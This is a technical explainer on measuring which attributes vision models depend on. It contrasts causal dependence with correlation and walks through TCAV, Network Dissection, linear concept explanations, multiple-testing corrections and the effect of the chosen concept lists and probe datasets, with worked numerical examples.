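# Finding what vision models depend on: concept lists, human inspection and automated agents

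## What it means for a vision model to depend on an attribute

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns numbers describing what the image shows. The most familiar kind, the image classifier, has a fixed list of classes, such as "vase", "bowl" and "lamp", and returns a number, called a *score*, for each. In many classifiers the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. CLIP, which matches images with text, instead turns a photograph and a phrase such as "a picture of a vase" into two lists of numbers. Its score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction. YOLOv8, an object detector, draws boxes around objects and gives each box a detection score. For all these models, the goal is to explain the score for a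 *target class*, meaning whatever people want the model to recognise.

Nearly all of these models are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers of many small elements called *units*. A unit combines numbers from the layer before it and passes on a result, its *activation* for that image. During training, an algorithm runs the network on labelled photographs and adjusts the strength of the connections between units so that the network's scores better match the labels. Nobody specifies what any single unit should respond to.

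Some units nevertheless have a recognisable role. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. One of those units responded to airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "runway" and "hangar". Researchers often learn what a unit responds to by looking at its *exemplars*, the real images that give the highest activation for a unit or the highest score for a class. Bau and colleagues also switched units off. The four units that mattered most for the class "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

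### How a model picks up a shortcut

Snow is a sensible cue for a ski-resort classifier, but training doesn't guarantee that a model will use sensible cues. In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when position was no longer tied to shape, so it had been using position.

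Real photographs also contain incidental cues that a model can use to predict the label. Cows mostly stand on grass, and classifiers that do well on ordinary cow pictures can fail on a cow at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that performed well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network could identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place in the picture, and use that hospital's pneumonia rate to make a fair guess at the diagnosis.

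Vision models can come to depend on the wrong attribute partly because labels carry so little information. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the example of a classifier that must separate waterbirds from landbirds. The training algorithm has only images and labels, which don't specify that the classifier should use the bird rather than the water behind it. If the background is easier to learn or less noisy than the bird's features, the model tends to learn to rely on it. Some misleading correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds spend time on water. Others come from how people collect data. For example, one photographer who signs every picture might have supplied all the waterbirds. Test photographs from the same collection have the same correlations, so a model that relies on them can still score well.

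The cue can also be something people cannot see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, recompressed the training photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection, so that images in the same class tended to share a JPEG compression setting. The more strongly the setting correlated with the class, the more an image's compression interfered with the trained network's recognition of its contents. The original photographs already had weak correlations between compression setting and class.

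### Dependence and correlation

An *attribute* is any property of an image that could affect the model's output, such as a colour, a background, a pose, a second object or a slight blur. Many attributes have never been named. A *concept* is an attribute that has a name and, usually, a set of example images.

A model has a *dependence* on an attribute if changing the attribute, while the rest of the image stays fixed, changes the model's output. (Some papers call this "reliance".) Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned the idea into a quantity. Write f(x) for the model's score on image x, and let the attribute A be either present (1) or absent (0). The dependence is then

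D(A) = E( f(x) | do(A = 1) ) − E( f(x) | do(A = 0) )

Here E means the average over images. The term "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and means setting the attribute by intervention, for example by editing flowers into or out of a picture. Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect. For an attribute with more than two values, such as colour, one compares the values in pairs.

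Correlation involves no intervention. It compares images that happen to have the attribute with images that happen to lack it:

G(A) = E( f(x) | A = 1 ) − E( f(x) | A = 0 )

The two formulas look similar but can give very different values. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour. Repainting a bar didn't change its prediction, so D was zero. But if the two orientations are equally common, a perfect classifier that gives vertical bars a 1 and horizontal bars a 0 will average 0.9 on the green images and 0.1 on the red ones, so G is 0.8 even though the classifier doesn't use colour. TCAV, a method that scores a model against named concepts, gave colour the highest possible score on this network.

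Causes are usually hard to establish because researchers cannot repeat an event with only one thing changed. They can run a trained model on any image they like, but it can be difficult to make an image in which only the attribute of interest has changed. Painting the cars out of a street scene is fairly easy. Measuring how a "doctor" classifier depends on gender would ideally involve replacing each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position, and Goyal and colleagues could only approximate such changes with an image-generating model. Their definition also assumes that one attribute can change alone, which fails when two attributes exclude each other.

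### A worked example

Suppose a classifier scores a hundred photographs of vases. The fifty with flowers average 0.90 for "vase", and the fifty without average 0.60. One might naturally conclude that flowers raise the model's score by 0.30.

Now somebody edits the flowers out of the first fifty photographs and leaves everything else as it was. The average falls only to 0.85. The original gap therefore splits in two:

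0.90 − 0.60 = (0.90 − 0.85) + (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.05 + 0.25

Only 0.05 of the difference comes from the flowers, and the other 0.25 comes from whatever else differs between the two groups. People who photograph a bouquet may put it near a window, while the empty vases stand in dim cupboards, in which case lighting is a likely cause. Darkening the first fifty photographs with the flowers still in them would test this.

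The figure of 0.05 covers only the fifty photographs that already had flowers. D averages over all hundred, so computing it also requires adding flowers to the other fifty. Suppose that this raises their average score from 0.60 to 0.69. The effect in that group is then 0.09, perhaps because a lower score has more room to rise, and D for the whole collection is 0.07. An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. If removing the flowers lowered the score by 0.20 in twenty-five photographs and raised it by 0.10 in the other twenty-five, the mean change would still be a drop of 0.05.

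Editing an image may also leave a visible flaw that itself lowers the model's score. The usual remedy is a matched control. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that normally accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. From the resulting error rate they subtracted the error rate on a question about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. The difference measured how much the surroundings led a model to report the erased object. It also predicted which of 18 models would more often report absent objects in unedited photographs, which is some reassurance that tests on edited images measure more than a model's reaction to editing.

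*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested eleven open models on images containing an unexpected object, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Turning that object grey made most of the models less likely to give the answer the image supports. The study used a different control, greying a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image, which had little effect.

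Confusing G with D has practical consequences. An earlier study compared the errors of commercial gender classifiers across groups of parliamentarians' portraits and found the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, trained their own classifiers and saw the same pattern on similar portraits. They then generated synthetic faces designed to differ only in chosen attributes, and had people rate every face to catch unintended changes. The portraits had pointed to gender and skin colour as the sources of error, but the synthetic faces pointed to gender, hair length, age and facial hair. Almost no light-skinned woman in the portraits had short hair, so the effects of hair length and skin colour were hard to separate. An engineer who had only the portrait result might collect more photographs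 of dark-skinned women when the training set lacked short-haired women of every skin colour. The synthetic faces changed the explanation for the higher error rate on dark-skinned women in the portraits, but that error rate was still real, and anyone using the classifier on similar people would have to account for it.

Measures of association can still suggest what to test. The tool SPELUNKA (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts how often something appears among the images a model ranks highest for a query and compares that with its frequency in the whole collection. For the query "person", smiling faces were more common among one model's top-ranked images than in the collection as a whole. Of 15 such associations, 14 had the same direction in a second collection of faces, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one collection. But smiling people may also differ from unsmiling people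 in pose or lighting in both collections, and only editing the images would separate the effect of the smile from the effects of those differences.

### Whether a dependence is harmful

Measuring a model's dependence on an attribute does not show whether that dependence is a problem. A *shortcut* is a dependence on an attribute that has no meaningful connection to the task. Many papers call this a "spurious correlation", although strictly the correlation is in the data and the shortcut is the model's use of it. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted hospital tags in X-rays to create such cases. They hold that judging whether a dependence is a shortcut ultimately takes expertise in the subject. A radiologist knows that a tag has no bearing on a patient's age, which the scores could not establish.

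Whether a dependence is a problem can also change with the task. Water in the background is a shortcut if a model should classify birds by their bodies, but it is the intended evidence if the model should classify them by habitat. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 papers on spurious correlations and found researchers objecting to them on four grounds: that they are irrelevant to the task, that they fail on new data, that a human would not use them, or that they do social harm. These grounds need not coincide, since a cue no human could use may still be reliable on new data. Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity to invisible pixel traces, a nuisance when recognising objects, partly explains why some models are good at spotting AI-generated images.

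### Three ways to search, and what each can miss

An investigator can use the definition of dependence to test a given attribute, but not to come up with attributes to test. An image has far more attributes than anyone could test.

One approach scores a trained model against each concept in a list fixed in advance, typically using a *probe dataset*, a set of images labelled with concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, note that such explanations rest on correlations between the labels and the model's outputs, so they measure something closer to G than to D. In a second approach, people look at the model's behaviour, for instance at its exemplars, and describe what they notice. In the most recent approach, a language model with tools for generating and editing images proposes attributes and tests them by experiment. Li, Lopez Camuñas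 and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used such an agent, SAIA, and reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom and that YOLOv8 detects pedestrians partly by the crosswalk.

Each approach has a *search space*, the set of attributes it can propose, test and report. If "flowers" is missing from the list, the list method will not report flowers, however strongly the model depends on them. A person can report only what she notices and can put into words. An agent can report an attribute only if its language model proposes it and its image tool can make the change, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's prior assumptions may narrow the hypotheses the agent tries.

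A *blind spot* of a method is an attribute that the model depends on but that lies outside the method's search space. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses the word differently, defining a classifier's "blindspot" as a coherent group of images on which it performs significantly worse. A method can have a blind spot even when the classifier has no blindspot in this second sense. For example, a model may depend on JPEG compression without failing on any group of images in the test set, and a person looking through its exemplars would see nothing wrong with them.

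## Testing a model against a prepared list of concepts

Sometimes an investigator already knows which attributes to check. For a vase classifier, the list might contain flowers, bright light and wooden tables. The investigator then measures how each concept relates to the model's score.

The best-known tool is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as an alternative to heatmaps, which colour the pixels that most affect a prediction. Heatmaps cover one image at a time and are hard to read. Kim and colleagues asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps whether a network relied more on a picture or on the caption printed in it, and they answered correctly only 52% of the time. TCAV gives a single number for a concept and a whole class, and it works on networks that are already trained. It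 needs the network's activations and gradients, so it doesn't work on a model that returns only answers.

### Running TCAV

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as 50 photographs with flowers, and several sets of random photographs of about the same size. Kim and colleagues sometimes managed with 30 images of a concept. Fangzhou Li, in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, recommends more than 50, and at least ten random sets.

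2. Choose a layer of the network, run all the images through it and record the activations. If the layer has m units, each image x becomes a list of m numbers, a(x), which one can picture as a point in a space with m dimensions.

3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the concept images' points from those of one random set. Its boundary is flat (a straight line if m is 2). The *concept activation vector*, v, is the arrow of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the concept's side. Keep some images back to check the classifier's accuracy. If it cannot tell flower photographs from random ones, v doesn't represent flowers.

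4. Write the model's score as f(x) = h(a(x)), where h is the part of the network after the chosen layer. For every photograph of the target class, compute the directional derivative, which measures how fast the score rises as the activations move a tiny distance ε along v:

   S(x) = lim (ε→0) [ h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each unit, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The score is usually the *logit*, the raw number that the network later converts into a probability.

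5. Report the share of the class's photographs for which S is positive:

   TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with each of the other random sets, keeping the concept images the same, and test whether the scores differ from what random directions would give.

In a small example, a layer has two units. The flower photographs have average activations of (5, 5), and the first random set averages (2, 1). One simple separator is a boundary at right angles to the arrow from the random average to the concept average. The arrow is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). A second random set averages (1, 2) and gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The table lists the sensitivities for five photographs of vases.

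| Photograph | Gradient | S, first random set | S, second random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | (−2, 2) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| E | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The TCAV score is 4/5 = 0.8 with the first random set and 2/5 = 0.4 with the second, although the two vectors are only 16 degrees apart. Anyone who ran the method once would conclude either that flowers raise the vase score or that they slightly lower it, depending on the random set. The scores differ because the gradients for photographs B and C are almost at right angles to both vectors, so a small tilt changes the sign of their sensitivities. The score also ignores the size of each sensitivity, so A's 2.0 counts no more than B's 0.2.

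### When a score means something

A single high TCAV score is weak evidence, because random directions often get high scores too. If the images in a class have similar gradients, almost any direction will have a positive sensitivity for nearly all of them or nearly none. In the extreme case, where everything after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so each vector scores exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Explaining Explainability* and exclude such layers.

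This is why the procedure includes repeated runs. Kim and colleagues typically fitted the vector 500 times and used a t-test, a standard test on averages, to check whether the mean score differed from 0.5. A common variant compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors, made by treating a random set as the concept. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 vectors per concept and use the average score of random vectors as the baseline, which is often close to 0.5 but need not be. In an example Li describes, with ten random sets, "striped" and "zigzagged" passed the test for the class "zebra" and "dotted" failed.

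The test accounts only for variation in which random images are drawn. If all the flower photographs also happen to be bright, every run repeats the same mistake, and the consistent scores look reliable. More runs also make smaller differences statistically significant. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. After 500 runs, a mean of 0.52 differs significantly from 0.5 at the 5% level, but after ten runs the mean would have to be about 0.64. The mean score and its spread are therefore worth reporting along with the test result.

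Kim and colleagues tried TCAV in a case where they could check the answer. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were wrong, and then tested each network without captions. All four still recognised cabs well, and TCAV gave the picture of the cab a high score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with it. They also used TCAV on a network that graded diabetic eye disease, and found that a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease raised the score for mild disease. The network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, so the finding gave doctors a plausible lead.

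A significant TCAV score is evidence of *sensitivity*, meaning that for most images in the class, a tiny step along v raises the class score (or lowers it, if the TCAV score is low). This does not establish the dependence D, because the step may not correspond to any possible photograph, and v may encode more than the concept it is labelled with. For example, Goyal and colleagues' bar classifier got the top TCAV score for colour without using colour.

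### Naming units and predicting scores

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, starts from the network's units rather than from a class. It needs a probe dataset in which people have outlined the concepts. The original dataset, Broden, has about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

In a convolutional layer, each unit produces an activation for every position in the image, so its output is a coarse map. For each unit, the method finds a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of its activations exceed across the whole dataset. It enlarges each map to the size of the image and marks the area M where the activation is above the threshold. It then compares M with the area L that people have labelled with a concept:

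overlap = (area in both M and L) / (area in M or L or both)

Both areas are totals over all the images. Suppose a unit's marked areas cover 1,000 pixels, the flowers cover 3,000, and 500 pixels are in both. The overlap is 500 / 3,500, or about 0.14. The unit is named after the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap is above 0.04. This threshold is low, so a named unit may miss most instances of its concept.

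A match means that the unit tends to be active where the concept appears. It doesn't show that any class score uses the unit, which is why Bau and colleagues separately switched units off in their study of ski resorts. The unit's name is also only the best match on the list. If a unit responds to petal shapes on wallpaper as well as in bouquets, and the list contains "flower" but not "petal shape", the unit will probably be labeled a flower detector.

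Linear concept explanations need no access to the inside of the network. The investigator records the model's score on every image in a probe dataset and fits a weighted sum of the concept labels to those scores:

f(x) ≈ b + w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + wₙcₙ(x)

Each c is 1 if the image has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The fitting usually includes a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. If the sum predicts the model's scores well on images not used in the fitting, the concepts with large weights form a compact description of the model's behaviour.

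The weights describe *correlation*, and they depend on what else is in the list. Go back to the hundred vases, where photographs with flowers averaged 0.90 and those without averaged 0.60. Suppose that flowers really add 0.07 to every score and bright light adds 0.46, and that 80% of the photographs with flowers are bright but only 30% of the others. With both concepts in the list, the fit recovers 0.07 and 0.46. If the list has only flowers, their weight becomes

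0.07 + 0.46 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30

More than three quarters of the weight on flowers is now due to the light, the missing concept, but the output doesn't show this. Poor predictions on new images can indicate that a concept is missing, but here flowers alone would still predict a good part of the variation.

### Testing a long list

A test at the 5% level passes an irrelevant concept one time in twenty. In a list of 1,190 concepts, roughly the size of Broden's, about 60 will therefore pass even if none matters (1,190 × 0.05 = 59.5). If 90 pass, as many as two thirds could be false positives, and there is no way to tell which from the individual results. Testing the same list on ten classes at each of five layers takes 59,500 tests, with almost 3,000 expected false positives.

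The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 1,190 concepts must then reach p < 0.000042, where p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the concept has no effect. This keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole list to at most 5%. Kim and colleagues divided by only two. Li advises dividing by the number of concepts, which is the safer rule for a long list. (If the analyst is also searching through classes and layers, those count as well.)

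This correction makes real effects harder to detect. With ten runs per concept, a mean score has to be more than seven standard errors from the baseline to pass, compared with about 2.3 for a single test. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,190, the next with 0.05/1,189, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

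The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows a few false positives in order to find more real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.05/1,190, and accepts every concept up to that rank. At rank 40, for example, the limit is about 0.0017. On average, at most 5% of the accepted concepts will be false positives, as long as the tests are independent or positively related. This is often the sensible choice when the next step is to edit images, because a few false positives add only a few extra experiments.

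Another option is to screen the list on half the images and retest the survivors on the other half. If 90 concepts survive, the Bonferroni limit for the retest is 0.05/90, or 0.00056.

The same problem affects the other two methods. Network Dissection picks the best of some 1,200 matches for each unit, so some overlap may be due to chance. Shuffling the unit's maps among the images shows how high the best overlap gets by chance alone. A linear explanation with 1,190 weights can fit almost any set of outputs on a few hundred images, so only its predictions on new images are evidence that it is correct.

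### How concept vectors go wrong

A concept can pass a statistical test because its vector is wrong, and correcting for multiple testing doesn't remove this kind of error. Nicolson and colleagues looked for such errors with Elements, a set of artificial images containing coloured and textured shapes. They chose which properties defined each class, so they knew which concepts a perfectly accurate network should use.

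One source of error is the choice of layer. The vector for "cross" raised the score for one class in one layer and lowered it in the next, although classifiers could detect crosses in both layers with over 93% accuracy. In a network trained on ImageNet, stripes appeared to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" when tested in a late layer, but the scores appeared insensitive to stripes when tested in earlier layers.

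There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Vectors in two layers mean the same thing only if, for every image, adding one to the earlier layer's activations has the same effect as adding the other to the later layer's activations. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the calculation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the earlier vector. Networks commonly use a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 then raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at zero, so no single later vector can match both cases.

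Their advice is to test several layers and count how often they agree. They score agreement as

|2 × (share of layers with a score above the random baseline − 0.5)|

This score is 1 if all the layers agree, 0.5 if three of four are on one side, and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, so layers usually agreed. But 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ImageNet results were at 0.5 or below, which is too many to safely rely on a single layer.

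A vector can also mix its own concept with a correlated one, which Nicolson and colleagues call *entanglement*. They trained one network on images in which colour and shape varied independently, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. In the second network, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in more similar directions, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which isn't defined by colour. The network recognised every striped triangle in the test set, so it could evidently do so without red. Red may still have affected the class score, since it was a reliable sign of a triangle in training, and recolouring the triangles would have shown whether it did.

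Researchers can check for entanglement by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of concept vectors and comparing the results with common sense. Vectors for opposite or supposedly unrelated concepts should not point in nearly the same direction. Another useful check, from Kim and colleagues, is to sort new images by their similarity to a concept vector and look at the top of the list. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, so the vector probably reflected business suits.

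The remaining problem is that a concept vector can depend on position. If the concept images have stripes only on the left, the vector comes to mean "stripes on the left". In a convolutional network, one can check for this by rearranging v into the layer's grid of positions and computing the length of the part of v at each position. Similar lengths across the grid suggest that position doesn't matter, while a patch of larger lengths means that the vector mostly reflects that part of the image. One can also create position-specific vectors deliberately. For a class that Nicolson and colleagues defined as striped triangles on the left, vectors for left-hand stripes scored high, while those for right-hand stripes often did no better than random ones.

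In one example, they trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted vectors for clinical signs such as irregular streaks and for possible shortcuts such as a ruler in the picture. The classifiers for the clinical signs were right only 50–65% of the time when the comparison images were random, and 60–75% of the time when the comparison images lacked the sign. The TCAV scores agreed across layers for many of the signs, and irregular features raised the melanoma score, as a dermatologist would expect.

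Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the scores for the clinical signs were not interpretable, so the scores could not show that the network used the same evidence as doctors. The cosine similarities between the concept vectors made no sense. The vector for regular blood vessels, for instance, resembled only the vector for *irregular* blood vessels, probably because the two concepts shared the same comparison images. The classifiers for rulers were much more accurate, but the results from one layer suggested that rulers raised the melanoma score and those from another suggested that they lowered it.

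People can also cause such errors on purpose. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) showed that subtle tampering with the concept images can make an important concept look irrelevant, or an irrelevant one look important. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness. The choice of comparison images is rather arbitrary but strongly affects the vector. An auditor should therefore collect both sets of images independently of anyone who wants the model to pass.

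### What has changed since the original method

Recent work has mostly replaced two parts of the 2017 recipe, the linear classifier and the counting of signs.

The classifier is trained to separate two groups of images, and the direction that best separates them can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose one unit responds to flowers and brightness, and a second responds only to brightness. If flower photographs are no brighter than the rest, the best way to detect flowers is to subtract the second unit's activation from the first's, which cancels out the brightness. The classifier's vector then points along (1, −1). If a class score depends only on the second unit, its gradient is (0, 1), and the sensitivity to "flowers" is negative for every image. By TCAV's measure, flowers count against the class, even though they have no effect on it.

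Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose using the difference between the two groups' average activations, as in the small example with two units. In the brightness case this gives (1, 0), and the sensitivity is correctly zero. To test this on real networks, they made pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and measured how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the direction of this change than the classifier's vector was. They also built artificial birds whose class depended on a single body part. In two of three networks, only the difference of averages gave that part the most extreme TCAV score possible, and in the third, all the methods did.

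Classifiers are still better at deciding whether an image contains a concept, and averages don't solve entanglement. If the flower photographs are brighter than the rest, their average is brighter too, so the vector includes brightness. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

The difference of averages is also quick to compute. Schnoor and colleagues show that when the sets of images are equally large, it points in exactly the same direction as the one found by FastCAV, another recent method, and in nearly the same direction as the one found by ridge regression, a common linear classifier, with a strong penalty on large weights.

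In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied the kind of instability seen in the five-vase example. They proved that the variance of a concept vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. In most of their experiments, though, the TCAV score did not stabilize as N grew, because sensitivities close to zero kept changing sign however precisely the vector was estimated. They recommend dividing the random images among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores, since the variance of the average falls as the number of runs grows.

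Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue that it is better to change the score. In place of a 1 or a 0 for each image, they use a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how clearly the sensitivity differs from zero:

score = average over class images of Φ( S(x) / τ(x) )

τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) due to sampling the concept and random images, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.98 and −2 to 0.02. Under their assumptions, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. They recommend fitting a single vector with all the random images at once.

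In the five-vase example, pooling the two random sets gives a vector halfway between the earlier ones, and the sensitivities of B and C become exactly zero. The original score is then 0.4, but a tiny tilt of the vector in one direction would make it 0.8. With the new score, B and C contribute 0.5 each. If the sensitivities of the other three vases are large compared with the noise, the total is about (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.6, which is also the average of the two original runs. In the mathematical model that Schnoor, Said and colleagues use, a version of their score that matches the multi-run average has about a third less variance.

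The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because one should average several runs when counting signs but pool the images when using the smooth score. The smooth score seems the better default for borderline concepts, although it requires an estimate of τ for every image and, like sign counting, doesn't correct a vector that points in the wrong direction.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that sensitivity cannot establish whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. Instead of measuring sensitivity, they erase concepts from the network's activations to find the minimal sets that preserve the prediction when everything else on the list is erased, and the minimal sets whose removal changes it. For some photographs of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve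 the prediction. Testing sets also reveals cases where either of two concepts is enough, so removing only one has no effect.

Their concept vectors come from CLIP's text encoder, so a new concept needs only a few captions instead of a folder of photographs. That makes a long list much easier to build, although "everything else" still covers only the concepts on the list. Erasing one concept can also change the strength of others, so a surprising result is worth checking with edited images.

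## Choosing the concepts and the test images

Every test in the previous section starts from a list of concepts and a set of images that show them. The investigator chooses both, and a different choice can change the result even when the model and method stay the same.

### Where lists come from

The oldest source is a dataset people have already labelled. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) merged five such datasets into Broden in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. Broden's 1,197 concepts include 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, with some overlap between the types. Coverage is uneven, with an average of about 59,000 sample images per colour but 38 per scene. A concept needs only ten to be included. No type covers lighting, camera angle or compression. Zhou and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if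 it detects a concept missing from Broden, even one a person would recognise at once.

For a specialised task, an expert can supply concepts that no general dataset has. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a haematologist who defines the visible features of cells. Experts can also name likely nuisances, such as hospital tags. Their time is expensive, but they may not have to label every image. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) combined a vision-language model's labels with expert ones. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, expert labels for 7% of the images brought concept accuracy to within about three points of that of a simple model trained on all the expert labels. But an expert's list reflects how experts do the task, which may not be how the model does it.

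CLIP makes much longer lists possible because it can score any phrase against any image without labels. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) used the 20,000 most common English words. It uses CLIP to score each word against every image in a collection, then chooses the word whose scores most closely follow a unit's activations. In a check of 500 random units, the chosen word was a good match for 65.5%.

Common words are a poor guide to what matters in an image. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) describes each image with a few words, and most of those words were nouns. The method also tends to use one precise word instead of several general ones, so "lemon" can replace "yellow" and "fruit", which is misleading if a classifier depends only on the color.

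The newest source is a language model, which writes a list of concepts for each class. For example, *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) prompts the model for ten phrases at a time, each one to three words long, and includes the phrases collected so far in the prompt. This takes little work and gives concepts that suit the class. But a language model given only the word "vase" will mostly list typical features of vases, such as a narrow neck or a glazed surface. Shortcuts often come from accidental patterns in the training photographs, which the class name doesn't reveal.

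A vision-language model can fill part of this gap, because it takes the actual images as input. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) combines 100 phrases that a language model generates about the class with 30 that a vision-language model generates about the particular image. The method returns the phrases closest to the features behind the prediction, even when none of the 130 fits well.

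### Two sets of images, two explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of images affects an explanation. They explained one network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both are subsets of Broden with labels for objects and their parts. For each class, they fitted a weighted sum of concepts to the network's predictions. The table gives the concepts with the largest weights for three of the ten classes they picked at random.

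| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

An investigator with only the Pascal images might report that the network relies partly on dogs to recognise corn fields. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The two collections also show the same places differently. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close views of a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

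Network Dissection had the same problem. Of 123 units that got a label from both datasets, 60 got very different ones (69 by the appendix's count). Unit 239, for example, was labeled a "pool table" detector using ADE20k and a "horse" detector using Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 passed the usual overlap threshold for both labels, so most of the disagreements can't be explained by units responding to both things.

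For TCAV, the comparison used 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined. In both datasets, the vectors did well at separating images with the concept from images without it, but the two datasets' vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The layer has 512 units, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the agreement was only slightly better than chance. Some of the difference may come from the linear classifier, since quite different vectors can separate the same images. Fitting two vectors for the same concept on separate halves of ADE20k would show how much of the difference arises this way.

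Ramaswamy and colleagues also offer a way to check whether a set of images suits a model. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The new layer could use all the network's features, yet it matched only 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits for any concept explanation fitted to the same images. The figure was 89.3% for a bird classifier tested on photographs from the same collection as its training images.

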